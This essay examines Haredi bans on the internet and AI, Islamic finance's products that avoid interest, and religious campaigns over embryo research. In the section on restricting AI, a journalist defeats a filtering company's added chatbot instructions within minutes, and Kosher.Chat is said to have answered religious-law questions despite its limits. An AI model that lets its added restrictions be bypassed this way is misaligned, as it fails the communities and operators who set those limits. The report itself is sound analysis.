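Haredi use has now reached the level that other Jewish Israelis had reached 15 years earlier. It barely changed between 2012 and 2017, then rose by 25 points in about five years, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic.

In a telephone survey of 795 Haredim, reported in the Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022), about 80% said they used the internet in their daily lives, compared with the official figure of 68%. Interviewers conducted the survey in 2021, according to Green's *Survey* (2022). A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The survey may have defined internet use more broadly, since it counted people who went online at pay-by-the-hour computer centres or on public tablets in synagogues. Half the Haredi public had no connection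 at home.

INSS cites official data from 2020 in which 70% of Haredim had no mobile phone with internet access and 85% stayed off social networks such as Facebook and Instagram. A research company estimated in 2021 that 78% of Haredi home connections had filters. INSS concludes from these figures that only about 15% of Haredim were defying their rabbis. That estimate is probably too low, because someone can avoid Facebook and still browse without a filter. The Israel Democracy Institute reported that half of Haredi internet users, or about a third of all Haredim, were on social networks, though that figure may include WhatsApp.

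If 84% of adults have a kosher phone and 30% have a phone with internet access, at least 14% must be in both groups. Some of them may have an approved work phone, and others may keep a second phone that the school doesn't know about. Surveys that record only the kind of phone a person has can't distinguish these cases.

INSS stresses that mobile internet use doubled from 15% to 30% after the rabbis permitted it for work in 2014, and infers that people had waited for permission. But smartphones were spreading everywhere in those years, and the rabbis may have permitted mobile internet because they could no longer prevent its use.

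The best evidence that many Haredim want limits comes from the 795 interviews. Over 80% worried about addiction and wasted time, and 76% about their children's moral education. Only 34% worried that internet use might harm marriage prospects or school admission. Most people with a filter did not want access to the services it blocked, and about half of those with filters used NetFree, which the Israel Internet Association describes as the strictest. People may not like to tell an interviewer that they obey out of fear, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the view that the system depends only on schools and matchmakers.

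The same survey found large differences between groups. About 84% of Lithuanian Haredim, the non-Hasidic heirs of the eastern European yeshivas, used the internet, compared with 74% of Sephardim. But about 20% of Sephardim used it on a mobile phone, compared with 13% of Lithuanians and 11% of Hasidim. Sephardim also leave Haredi life far more often than Hasidim do. Phones might contribute to this, or people with looser ties to the community might be more willing both to carry a smartphone and to leave.

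### The rulings on AI

The rabbinical court of the Skver Hasidim banned AI on April 27, 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. *Hasidic approaches to AI* (Cooper, 2025) notes that the judges treated AI as a form of internet access. They called it "an open internet without any filter", which put it under an existing prohibition, and forbade it even over an ordinary telephone. In The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech*, Yossi Gestetner, a marketing executive active in the Hasidic community, said the closest precedent he knew was the 1950s ban on television. He said rabbis usually issued guidelines on technology, and that New Square had every device found anywhere else.

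By early summer, the heads of both branches of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group, and of both branches of Bobov had also warned their followers against AI, as Gold reported in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology*. Two filtering companies blocked every AI website until they could find a way to filter them.

At the Lakewood meeting of January 4, 2026, Hasidic, Lithuanian and Sephardi leaders asked people to fast for a whole day if they could and for half a day if they couldn't. They also agreed to promote phone lines that block AI services, according to Lakewood Alerts. The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* reported that a second gathering followed that Thursday, but that the organisers had still not set a date for the fast. Other Haredim joked about an "AI-generated fast", and Byron writes that some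 Haredi groups argued that AI had legitimate, kosher uses.

The Gur letter of February 2026 banned interaction with AI but still allowed some uses of it. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), an investigation for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, reports that the letter forbade free conversation with a chatbot, even for work. It permitted limited, filtered tools that produce technical output without conversation, under the guidance of an oversight centre.

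In late May, Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the Satmar branches, gave an emergency address that Satmar institutions around the world broadcast live. He said that families could once keep computers, videos and smartphones out of the house, but that AI was available on every phone, "even on a kosher phone". He required anyone who knew of a person using AI to report it to that person's school or institution, according to Israel National News. Teitelbaum had already told his followers to stay away from AI in 2023. That he asked them to report one another three years later suggests that most of them had not listened.

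Within days of the Skver ban, a member of Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for its outreach to other Jews, created Kosher.Chat, a restricted version of ChatGPT. It was not supposed to give authoritative answers on religious law, but Cooper notes that it answered such questions anyway. Kosher AI, KosherGPT and RavGPT followed, and it is unclear which rabbis, if any, supervise them.

### Toil, souls and the authority of rabbis

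The Skver judges' reasoning would allow AI if somebody could filter it properly. The argument from toil (*ameilut*) would rule out even filtered AI, at least for religious study, because a machine can't do a man's studying for him, just as a friend can't go to the gym for him. Byron reports that the Lakewood rabbis extended this argument to the commandments in general, which a machine can't perform for a person.

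They also argued that Jewish teaching on the Torah has a divine character only if it comes from a Jew, who has a soul. The leader who spoke anonymously to Keene said that when two Jews study together, a divine spark in each connects with the other, and that replacing one of them with a machine makes the exchange "sterile". This argument would rule out even an AI study partner that asked hard questions and made its user work more, which the argument from toil might allow.

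Neither argument rules out an accountant using AI for a spreadsheet. The argument from toil also does not settle how much help is too much, since students already rely on printed commentaries, including Rashi's own. A defender could reply that a commentary still leaves the reader with work to do, but a chatbot could be set up to do the same. Moshe Koppel, a computer scientist, built Rav Dicta, a chatbot based on rabbinic literature, after Chabad representatives approached him in 2025. He says it is mainly for learning and should not replace a living rabbi, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026).

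Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, a Sephardi authority on Jewish law in Israel, worries more about people taking their questions to a chatbot instead of a rabbi. A rabbi tells a questioner what to do, while a chatbot lists the opinions on each side, and Chuta expects people to choose the easiest. He told Spiriton that even if AI never made a mistake, it would be "a rabbi that gives permission for everything". Better models would make this worse because people would trust them more.

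Other Orthodox writers reject the whole approach. Rabbi Gil Student argues in *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age* (2026) that AI is a tool, and that Jews should ask how to use it for holy purposes, as they did with the telephone, which carries gossip but also lets people call their elderly parents. Cooper reaches a similar conclusion from Hasidic mysticism, which has a category for things such as eating and speaking that are neither holy nor impure until people use them. Their argument answers the claim that AI is inherently corrupting, but it has less force against the argument from toil, because Student and Cooper could accept that AI is a neutral tool and still think that a man has not studied if AI does the work for him.

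### Are the bans failing, or slowing and shaping use?

A ban that members ignore can be seen as a failure, and rabbis who permit filtered access as only admitting defeat. But partial compliance may still make people adopt a technology later, use it for fewer things and keep it away from children.

The internet figures support the second reading. The total ban failed, but in 2020 only 13% of Haredi children and teenagers used the internet, compared with 75% of other Jewish Israelis under 18, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Haredi adults mostly went online from computers, while other Israelis mostly used their phones. Some of the 15-year delay would probably have happened without the rabbis' rulings, though, because a third of Haredi families are poor, compared with 14% of other Jewish families, and many men study instead of taking jobs that require a computer.

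AI will be harder to restrict in the same way. A filter can block a website by its address or check a page before showing it, but a chatbot writes a new answer to every question from a single address. One Israeli filtering company therefore adds its own instructions to the chatbot's. Spiriton got past them in a few minutes at a computer centre in Bnei Brak with the strictest filtering. The chatbot described the harms of conversion therapy to a user posing as a yeshiva student attracted to men, and encouraged a supposed student to enlist in the army. Most customers may never try to defeat the filter as Spiriton did, but the founder of TAG, an organisation that filters devices for Orthodox Jews, admits that it cannot yet control AI effectively, according to NEWSru.co.il.

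Strict filtering can also lead people to give up their filters. David, a 32-year-old from a conservative Lithuanian community, told Spiriton that several of his friends had removed theirs because attempts to filter AI had made it useless for work. Chuta, who strongly opposes AI, says two of his daughters use it in their jobs, one in graphic design and one in accounting. Removing a filter also removes its protection against everything else on the internet, so a rule against AI could weaken the older and more successful rules.

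AI can also reach people who would never approach an outsider. Malki, 21, grew up in an insular Hasidic community in Israel, believing that the organisations that help people leave were monsters. She asked a chatbot instead, first about daily life and later about how to tell her parents she was leaving. Hers is only one case, and she might have left without the chatbot. Buck Shlegeris expects AI to help closed communities keep their children, but that would require parents to control which AI the children talk to.

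We have very little data on how many Haredim use AI. In an informal American survey in 2025 by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents used it at least weekly, and two-thirds asked it questions about religious law. The survey probably reached mostly people who are comfortable online, so the 94% is not an estimate for all Haredim. But the survey does show that some Haredim ask AI about religious law, the use that worries Chuta most.

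Researchers could test the two readings by asking the same questions every year in groups that ban AI, such as Satmar and Gur, and in Lithuanian communities that mostly accept it with a filter. They would need to ask what people use AI for, on which device and with what filter. If the bans are failing, use in the Hasidic groups should catch up within a few years and include private conversations at home. If the bans are shaping use, it should stay lower in those groups, or at least remain mostly filtered and for work. A survey of 795 people would be too small, because even if a third of them were Hasidim, the margin of error would be about six points for Hasidim as a whole and much larger for any one dynasty.

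People may also hide forbidden use from an interviewer, so company records would help. Filtering companies know how many customers remove their software, and phone companies know how many calls go from kosher lines to AI services before and after the committee blocks a number. To find out how much of any delay the rabbis cause, researchers would have to compare Haredim with other Jewish Israelis of similar age, income and occupation.

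Figures for teenagers would be the most useful, because teenagers rarely need AI to earn a living. If Haredi teenagers talk to chatbots as much as other Israeli teenagers do, the rules no longer protect the group that most Haredi parents are trying to protect.

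## What happens when a religious ban becomes an industry

Companies that sell filtered phones to Haredim offer a permitted version of something Haredi rabbis consider dangerous. Islamic finance does this on a much larger scale. Islamic law forbids lending at interest, and since the 1970s banks have built an industry worth trillions of dollars on products that avoid interest.

Islam's ban on interest is the best available example of what happens to a religious rule when large companies can make money by complying with it. The ban reached institutions that Amish and Haredi rules have barely touched. Banks redesigned their contracts, regulators wrote separate standards, and a few states tried to impose the rule on everyone. The comparison with refusing technology is useful but inexact, because finance is a practice rather than a machine like the car an Amish farmer refuses.

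### Interest and uncertainty

*Riba* is Arabic for "increase", and most Muslim scholars apply the word to any interest on a loan, however low. A lender who charges interest earns the same whether the borrower's business does well or fails. These scholars say an investor should instead take some of the risk, for example by trading goods, renting out property or investing in a partnership.

*Gharar* means excessive uncertainty about what the parties to a contract are exchanging. The traditional example is selling fish that are still in the sea. Many scholars object to ordinary insurance because a customer pays premiums without knowing whether he will ever get anything back. Islamic insurers therefore ask customers to donate to a shared pool, which pays their claims and belongs to them collectively.

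Customers are supposed to share risk with one another through the pools, but the company's shareholders sometimes end up bearing it, as they would at an ordinary insurer. The Islamic Financial Services Board, which sets standards for the industry, describes the problem in its *Islamic Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026). Managers take their fee from the pool before it has paid any claims, and competition with ordinary insurers stops them from raising prices to make up the difference. Shareholders then cover the shortfall with interest-free loans. In one example, a pool's accumulated deficit rose from 84% of shareholders' equity in 2021 to 168% in 2025, and the shareholders wrote off the loans.

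### Buying a car, raising cash and issuing a bond

In a *murabaha*, a bank buys something that a customer wants and resells it to her at a higher price, payable later. For example, an Islamic bank might buy a $20,000 car and sell it to her for $22,000, payable over a year. An ordinary bank would lend her the $20,000 at 10% interest. If she pays in one sum at the end of the year, she owes $22,000 either way, but the amounts differ if she pays in other ways.

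| How she pays | Murabaha | Loan at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One sum after a year | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Twelve monthly payments | $22,000 in total | About $21,100 in total |
| One sum, six months late | $22,000 | About $23,100 |

With monthly payments, the murabaha costs about $900 more, because she returns much of the money early while the mark-up stays the same. She is in effect paying about 18% interest. A bank that had to compete with 10% loans would probably lower its price to about $21,100. If she pays late, however, the murabaha is cheaper, because the bank can't raise a price that both sides have agreed. (Many Islamic banks discourage late payment by requiring a donation to charity.)

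The other difference is that the bank has to own the car before selling it. If someone wrecks the car before then, the bank bears the loss. This is a real commercial risk if the bank owns the car for a month, but hardly any risk over a few minutes.

A murabaha does not help a customer who needs cash, so banks offer *tawarruq*. The bank buys $20,000 of metal, sells it to her for $22,000 due in a year, and then sells it to somebody else on her behalf for $20,000. She never sees the metal, but she now has $20,000 and owes $22,000. Banks also use the trade in reverse to pay depositors a fixed return. Trouble in the metal market can still disrupt these deals. In 2022, nickel prices became so volatile that a major exchange suspended trading, and the IFSB reports that banks had to halt their nickel-based deals.

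*Sukuk* are certificates that serve the same purpose as bonds. A bondholder has lent money, while a sukuk holder is supposed to own part of an asset or business, such as a leased building, and receive part of what it earns. *Purchase Undertakings in Recent Sukuk Issuances* (Motani and Coats, 2019) explains that in practice investors typically receive a pre-set amount, which may be based on an interest rate. The organisation raising the money also usually signs a promise to buy the assets back.

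### How large the industry is and who approves its products

The IFSB puts the whole industry at $4.4 trillion in 2025, up 13.4% from a year earlier. Islamic banks held $3.05 trillion of this, and sukuk accounted for another $1.1 trillion. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial systems, put the assets of all banks at $191.3 trillion at the end of 2024. Islamic banks therefore hold about 1.6% of the world's banking assets, but they hold 34% of banking assets in Malaysia, 76% in Saudi Arabia and 100% in Iran, Sudan and Somalia.

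Each Islamic bank has a board of religious scholars, usually called a Shariah board, which decides whether its products comply with Islamic law. The bank normally chooses and pays these scholars, so they have some reason to look for a way to approve what it wants to sell. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI) publishes standards for Islamic financial contracts. Some countries make these standards compulsory, while others treat them only as guidance. Malaysia's central bank has its own council of scholars, whose rulings bind the boards inside banks. No worldwide authority controls Islamic finance the way one rabbinical committee controls kosher phones in Israel.

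These authorities disagree about tawarruq, in which a person buys goods on credit and sells them to someone else for cash. In April 2009, a council of scholars from Muslim countries ruled in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Essence and Types of Tawaruq (Fiqh Compliant vs Bank Structured)* (2009) that this is allowed if the person sells the goods independently. The council prohibited the version in which the financier arranges the sale, calling it a trick for getting cash now in exchange for a larger debt later. Jordan's official Iftaa' Board has also forbidden the arranged version.

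But the academy could not make banks obey. That August, Zawya (2009) reported that a major Islamic bank in Malaysia had launched a tawarruq product based on mobile phone airtime, and that a prominent Gulf advisory firm had approved the arranged version. *Strengthen the practice, rather than prohibiting it*, a scholar's article in Islamic Finance News, called for better rules instead of a ban. Sixteen years after the academy's ruling, trades of this kind supplied nearly three-quarters of the money that eight large Islamic banks borrowed from other banks, according to IFSB. Standard Chartered's *How Islamic finance can bridge tradition and tomorrow* describes a 2025 conference in Kuala Lumpur where bankers, scholars and regulators were still discussing whether to reform, regulate or replace the practice.

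### The charge that only the wording changed

Mahmoud El-Gamal, an economist at Rice University, calls much of Islamic finance "Shari'a arbitrage". In his account, bankers begin with an ordinary financial product and pay lawyers and scholars to rebuild it using medieval forms of contract. Customers pay for the extra steps but get little economic benefit. He thinks the law has worthwhile aims that other institutions, such as mutual banks owned by their customers, might serve better. Timur Kuran, an economist at Duke University, is more sceptical. He argues that Islamic economics developed in the twentieth century mainly to give Muslims a distinct identity, and that Muslim societies have long paid interest under other names.

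Research on Malaysia supports much of this criticism. Chong and Liu (2009), in *Islamic banking*, found that only a negligible part of Islamic bank financing involved sharing profits and losses, and that returns on Islamic deposits closely followed ordinary deposit rates. In *Are deposit and investment accounts in Islamic banks in Malaysia interest-free?*, al-Anwar, Muhammad and Iskandar (2014) found that changes in interest rates at ordinary banks affected the rates at Islamic banks, but not the reverse. One reason, according to *The impact of monetary policy on Islamic bank financing*, is that Islamic banks set their mark-ups by adding a premium for the customer's credit risk to an ordinary interest rate. Azmat, Azad and colleagues, in *Islamic banking not free from interest*, conclude that the main Islamic products differ from ordinary ones only in their "legal lexicon".

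Similar prices don't prove that two products are the same. A halal butcher may charge as much for lamb as the shop next door. Malaysian savers can move their money between Islamic and ordinary banks, so competition would bring the returns together even if the contracts worked very differently. The correlation between the two rates in *Is there any Causality between the Islamic Banks' Deposit Returns* (Samad, 2022) is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem.

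A bad year is a better test. Some Islamic accounts pay depositors a share of the bank's investment profits, and by contract those depositors should also bear losses. IFSB reports that banks in most countries prevent this by building up reserves in good years and giving up part of their own profit in bad ones. As a result, depositors earn roughly what an ordinary account would pay and rarely lose anything. This is strong evidence, partly because IFSB exists to promote the industry's stability and leaves religious law out of its analysis. It is concerned that regulators may underestimate the risks of banks that look Islamic on paper but behave like ordinary ones.

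### Taqi Usmani's objection to sukuk

The most damaging criticism came from inside the industry, from Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani scholar who chaired AAOIFI's Shariah council. Euromoney's *Islamic finance* reports that in 2007 he said most sukuk violated Islamic principles. *Sukuk and their Contemporary Applications*, a paper republished by IslamiCity, sets out his reasons and describes how issuers gave sukuk the features of bonds.

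Most sukuk paid investors a percentage based on interest rates. If the business earned more, its manager kept the extra as an "incentive". Usmani imagined a business that should earn 15% when interest rates are 5%. Bad management reduces the return to 10%, but the manager still keeps everything above 5% as a reward for good management. Usmani thought this objectionable but did not declare it prohibited.

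Usmani did declare two other features unlawful. If the business earned too little, the manager lent investors the difference. When the sukuk ended, the manager bought the assets back at their original price, regardless of their current value. As long as the manager could pay, investors were therefore certain to recover their money and had no share in any gain or loss. Usmani wanted managers to pay the market value or a price agreed at the time of sale, and he told Shariah boards to follow AAOIFI's standards.

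AAOIFI issued a statement on sukuk in February 2008, according to Rilk's *Challenging parameters* (2019). The market kept growing, and issuers sold a record $234.5 billion of sukuk in 2025. IFSB reports that governments selling sukuk at home generally pay about the same return as on comparable bonds, or slightly less. Investors evidently don't treat sukuk as shares in a risky business, though these returns don't show how many recent sukuk would pass Usmani's tests.

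Usmani also explains how scholars came to approve products they disliked. The first Islamic banks were few and short of capital, so scholars allowed some legal stratagems to help them get started. They expected the banks to move gradually towards sharing profit and risk. Instead, he writes, banks competed to copy more features of ordinary finance, and some blamed credit rating agencies, which would not give sukuk a good rating unless investors were sure to get their money back. IFSB adds that customers want predictable payments and that existing accounting rules suit debt better than partnerships. The stratagems were meant to be temporary but became permanent because they suited nearly everyone in the market.

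### What defenders say

Some believers hold that a contract can comply with the ban without changing the economic result. The Qur'an mentions people who say that trade is just like riba, and says that God has permitted trade and forbidden riba. On this view, a woman who buys a car through a murabaha has obeyed God even if she pays the same as her neighbour pays on a loan. Comparing their payments can't refute this view. But the view doesn't answer Usmani, who believes that God forbade riba partly so that people who invest together would share profits fairly.

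Defenders also argue that tying finance to real assets limits reckless lending. Many observers credited this link when Islamic banks came through the early part of the 2008 financial crisis relatively well, but IFSB notes that later research gave mixed results. Its own figures suggest that the benefit depends on how faithfully banks apply the idea. IFSB compared two countries where murabaha and tawarruq dominate with two where banks share more profit and risk. Lending rose well above its long-term trend and grew faster than the banks' core capital in the first two countries, but stayed close to its trend in the other two. IFSB acknowledges that comparing four countries that differ in many other ways can't establish the cause. Still, the results are a reason to think that Islamic finance could change outcomes if more of it shared risk.

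Islamic banks also refuse to finance certain businesses, including breweries and casinos. This gives customers who care where their savings go a promise that an ordinary bank doesn't make. The refusal probably has little effect on the excluded businesses in most countries, since they can borrow elsewhere.

The best practical defence of Islamic banks is that they give access to finance to devout Muslims who would otherwise keep their cash at home. These customers can save safely, buy a house and expand a business, and they benefit even if their accounts work almost exactly like ordinary ones. Chong and Liu attribute the industry's rapid growth mainly to the worldwide Islamic revival, not to any advantage of profit-sharing. Their finding supports Kuran's point about identity, but it also suggests that Islamic banks are meeting a demand that ordinary banks did not.

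### Abolishing interest by law

Pakistan has gone further than most countries in trying to apply the ban on interest to everyone. Its constitution long required the state to eliminate riba "as early as possible". In the 1980s, Zia-ul-Haq's military government had banks replace interest with profit-sharing accounts and mark-ups, but judges later found that the mark-ups often amounted to interest. A 1999 court ruling against interest led to years of appeals and legal reviews, according to Salaam Gateway. In April 2022, the Federal Shariat Court, which reviews laws for compliance with Islam, ordered the government to make the banking system interest-free by the end of 2027.

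Pakistan's parliament added a deadline to the constitution in October 2024. Profit's *26th amendment sets Jan 2028 deadline to end Riba* quotes the new wording, which tells the state to eliminate riba "as far as practicable, by the 1st of January, 2028". Dawn points out that this gives the government flexibility and does not make the change legally binding.

Pakistan is unlikely to meet the deadline in full. Islamic institutions held 22.9% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2025, two years before the deadline, although their assets grew 14.1% in the last quarter of that year, according to State Bank of Pakistan's *Islamic Banking Bulletin December 2025* (2025). The central bank has made conversion easier. A bank pays no licence fee to convert a branch, and it can treat customers' current accounts as converted after sending two notices, now only 15 days apart, according to The News'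 *SBP revises criteria for converting conventional banking branches into Islamic ones*. In August 2026, the central bank's governor said the government had adopted a clear strategy for interest-free banking after 2027, according to The News' *SBP facilitates transition to Islamic finance, says central bank's governor* (2026).

The government's own debt will take longer. The News' *Despite constitutional amendment hitting riba interest payments in trillions to continue* reports that the state will keep paying interest on existing loans until they fall due, and only then replace them. The 2026–27 budget sets aside more than 8 trillion rupees for interest, over 70% of it for local banks. Many of those banks will officially be Islamic by then. Even if Pakistan converts every bank and loan on time, it could satisfy the constitution largely with murabaha and tawarruq, and borrowers might notice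 little change except in the paperwork.

Medieval Christians also found ways around a ban on interest. Church councils condemned usury, which then meant any charge for a loan, and threatened persistent usurers with excommunication and the denial of Christian burial. Theologians gradually allowed lenders to claim compensation for losses or missed profits. Merchants hid interest in the exchange rates between currencies. Some investors used a "triple contract", in which they joined a partnership, paid their partner to insure their capital, and sold him their uncertain profits for a fixed annual sum. Each contract was lawful alone, but together they produced a loan at interest, much as the features Usmani criticised turn a sukuk into a bond. In 1515 a Church council approved charitable pawnshops that charged borrowers for their running costs, and in 1545 England legalised interest of up to 10%.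 By the nineteenth century, Church officials in Rome were telling confessors not to trouble Catholics who charged the legal rate. The Christian ban faded as its exceptions grew, whereas the Islamic ban has kept its authority even as an industry has developed around it.

### What a certified "permitted AI" would need

Islamic finance suggests that a religious rule can last and support large institutions while changing outcomes very little. The same could happen with AI products that religious authorities certify. A certified chatbot might avoid a few forbidden subjects, while its users do much the same things with it as other people do with ordinary chatbots.

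To avoid this, the certifier would have to define the rule by its purpose and test whether a product serves it. Suppose rabbis want students to keep toiling over religious texts. They could ban a chatbot from writing commentaries, but a developer might comply by having it produce "study notes" instead. A developer would find it harder to get around a test of whether students can explain a new passage without the chatbot after using it for three months. The certifier should also give an ordinary chatbot to a similar group of students. If both groups scored the same, the seal would mean as little as the label on a "profit-sharing" account that always pays the ordinary interest rate.

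The people who grant the seal should not depend on the developer for their income, and a developer refused by one board should not be able to hire a more lenient one. Communities could pay for the testing and agree to recognise a single standard. A single certifier would have a lot of power, so it should publish the reasons for its decisions. It should also put an expiry date on any concession, because Usmani's account shows how easily a temporary permission becomes normal practice.

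A certifier would find it harder to control the underlying model. Islamic banks follow ordinary interest rates partly because they compete with conventional banks, and a certified chatbot would probably run on a model from one of the few companies that build frontier AI. Restrictions added to another company's model can fail, as Kosher.Chat's did. The certifier would need advance notice of each new version, time to test it and the ability to withdraw its seal from products already in use.

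Even a well-designed certificate might fail because customers don't want what it protects. Most depositors seem to prefer a predictable return to sharing the risk, and many students would probably prefer a chatbot that does their work for them.

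## Whether religious campaigns change the law on embryos, cloning and fertility treatment

Catholic and evangelical campaigners have tried for decades to write their view of the human embryo into law. They have had more influence over what governments pay for than over what doctors and patients may do.

### Contraception

Pope Paul VI rejected artificial birth control in *Humanae Vitae* (1968), an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching. He argued that decisions about having children involve a person's eternal calling as well as biology, psychology and population. Most members of the commission advising him had favoured a change, but he wrote that he could not treat its conclusions as definitive, partly because its members disagreed about the moral rules. He still allowed married couples to avoid pregnancy by having sex only at infertile times, a practice called natural family planning.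 He also asked governments to make laws that upheld the same morality.

Few Catholics obeyed the Church's ban on contraception. The Guttmacher Institute's *Guttmacher Statistic on Catholic Women's Contraceptive Use* (2012) reports that 98% of American Catholic women of reproductive age who had ever had sex had used a method other than natural family planning. Jones's *People of All Religions Use Birth Control and Have Abortions* gives 99.0% for Catholics in 2017 and 99.6% for women with no religion.

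The teaching may still have had an effect, since a woman who took the pill for a month at 19 and followed the Church's rule ever after would count as a user in these figures. The political scientist Ryan Burge found larger differences for particular methods. In his analysis for Religion News Service, 68% of Catholics had used the pill, compared with 74% of evangelicals and 81% of mainline Protestants. But only 20% of Catholics had ever tried the rhythm method, a form of natural family planning, about the same share as other people. A survey by America Magazine, a Catholic publication, also found that one in five Catholic women who had married or lived with a partner had practised natural family planning.

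The Church has little means of enforcing its rule against contraception, because a married couple can use the pill without anyone else knowing. Amish neighbours, by contrast, can see a car, and a Haredi school can check a phone number.

Where Catholics were a large majority, they could put the teaching into law for a time. Ireland banned the import and sale of contraceptives in 1935, and adults could not buy condoms without a prescription until 1985. Long before then, Irish doctors were prescribing the pill as a "cycle regulator", which let women take it legally because it was not prescribed as a contraceptive.

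Members who ignore a teaching on birth control may still support a campaign about embryos. Giving up contraception would change most couples' lives, while opposing embryo research changes nothing for most believers, since few of them are biologists. In the 1990s, no patient depended on a treatment from the research either.

### The American fight over stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos about five days old and can develop into almost any type of cell in the body. Researchers hope to use them to replace cells that patients lose to illnesses such as diabetes and Parkinson's disease. Removing the cells destroys the embryo, and many Catholics and evangelicals regard this as killing a human being.

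Congress limited federal funding for embryo research before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, a briefing for members of Congress, explains that a budget rule called the Dickey-Wicker amendment has applied every year since 1996. The amendment bars federal money for creating embryos for research and for research that destroys them, but it doesn't restrict private money. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the cells in 1998 with funding from a company called Geron.

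A lawyer in Bill Clinton's administration then concluded that embryonic stem cells were not themselves embryos, so scientists could use federal money to study them if somebody else had paid to destroy the embryo. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, invited proposals in 2000, but George W. Bush became president before it had made any grants.

On August 9, 2001, Bush announced a compromise. Scientists could use federal money to study existing stem cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, but not lines created later. Bush (2001) said in *The President's Radio Address* that for the existing lines "the life and death decision has already been made", and that paying for research on new ones would encourage people to destroy more embryos. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), more than 60 lines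 existed, but in practice federally funded scientists had 21. Most of those had grown alongside mouse cells, which made them poor candidates for treating patients.

The decision divided opponents of embryo research, Christianity Today's *Stem Cells* reported. The National Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group, said in *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos* that the president had "acted to save the lives that he could". Others were dismayed that the government would pay for any research that had begun with the destruction of embryos. Bush had given scientists much less than Clinton planned, but he was the first president to fund this research. By July 2006 his administration had made more than $90 million available for it, according to the White House's *Message to the House of Representatives* (2006).

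By then the campaigners no longer had a majority in Congress. Marus (2006), in *Bush vetoes bill to expand embryonic stem-cell research*, reports that the House voted 238–194 and the Senate 63–37 to fund research on new stem-cell lines made from embryos that fertility clinics would otherwise discard. Fifty House Republicans and 19 Republican senators supported the bill. Bush vetoed it and appeared with 18 families who had "adopted" other couples' spare embryos and raised the children. In *A Courageous Veto*, an evangelical commentary, Mohler (2006) thanked him for defending the dignity of the embryo. The House voted 235–193 to override the veto, 51 votes short of the required two-thirds.

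A sympathetic president and a minority of Congress could therefore keep the limit on funding, but could not have banned private research, which would have required a new law.

California had already begun to replace the missing money. In 2004, 59% of its voters approved Proposition 71, which set aside $3 billion for stem cell research and created an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), to spend it. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, although CIRM's *Our History* says that no federal funding for this type of research existed at the time of the vote. Spread over ten years, California's $3 billion would come to $300 million a year, more than 12 times the federal amount, but it also paid for other kinds of stem cell research. In 2020 voters approved another $5.5 billion.

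President Barack Obama reversed Bush's rule in March 2009. Opponents sued, arguing that the Dickey-Wicker amendment forbade funding research on the cells because such work was part of research that destroyed embryos. A judge halted the funding for about two weeks in 2010, but an appeals court rejected the argument, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013. By then NIH had approved 200 lines. The amendment remained in force throughout Obama's presidency, so scientists still needed non-federal money to create a new line.

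### What the 2001 rule did to research

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how far Bush's rule set American scientists back. To measure how many scientists were building on the discovery of human embryonic stem cells, they counted the later papers that cited 16 early papers on the subject, taken from a list NIH published in June 2001. Other countries were catching up with the United States in many sciences, so this count alone could have been misleading. For comparison, they also counted the papers that cited 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but Bush's rule covered only stem cells.

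Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose American and foreign scientists published equal numbers of papers in each field before 2001. If Americans later published 80 papers for every 100 foreign ones on RNA interference, but only 40 for every 100 on embryonic stem cells, the estimated effect of the policy would be a 50% fall in American stem cell papers, because 40 is half of 80.

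American output was about 59% lower than expected in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Furman and colleagues also found a fall of about 51% in 2001. Bush's August announcement is unlikely to explain much of that, since they assume a delay of six months to a year between starting a project and publishing it. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put the invited proposals on hold. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the earlier uncertainty about it.

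The result also depends on the comparison group. When the researchers compared embryonic stem cells with other stem cells, only the fall in 2002 and 2003 was clear. They give this comparison less weight because scientists who lost funding for embryonic cells could easily switch to adult or animal ones, so the policy probably affected both groups.

Scientists with access to other money recovered best. At the 25 leading American research universities, output fell by about 33% on average, then recovered almost completely after 2003. At other American institutions it fell by about 46% and recovered only in part. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Even well-known scientists found private funding a burden, because they had to keep privately funded work physically separate from federally funded work. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science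 at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said he was limiting his work on embryonic cells because it took time and resources from other research.

Working with scientists abroad also helped. The number of papers Americans wrote with them fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number Americans wrote without foreign co-authors fell much further.

A later study found less damage. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and found that American scientists had contributed 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. They concluded that the rule had no significant effect on the total. The two studies can be reconciled, since both found a slump in the early 2000s and a later recovery, and a share calculated over a whole decade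 hides a few bad years.

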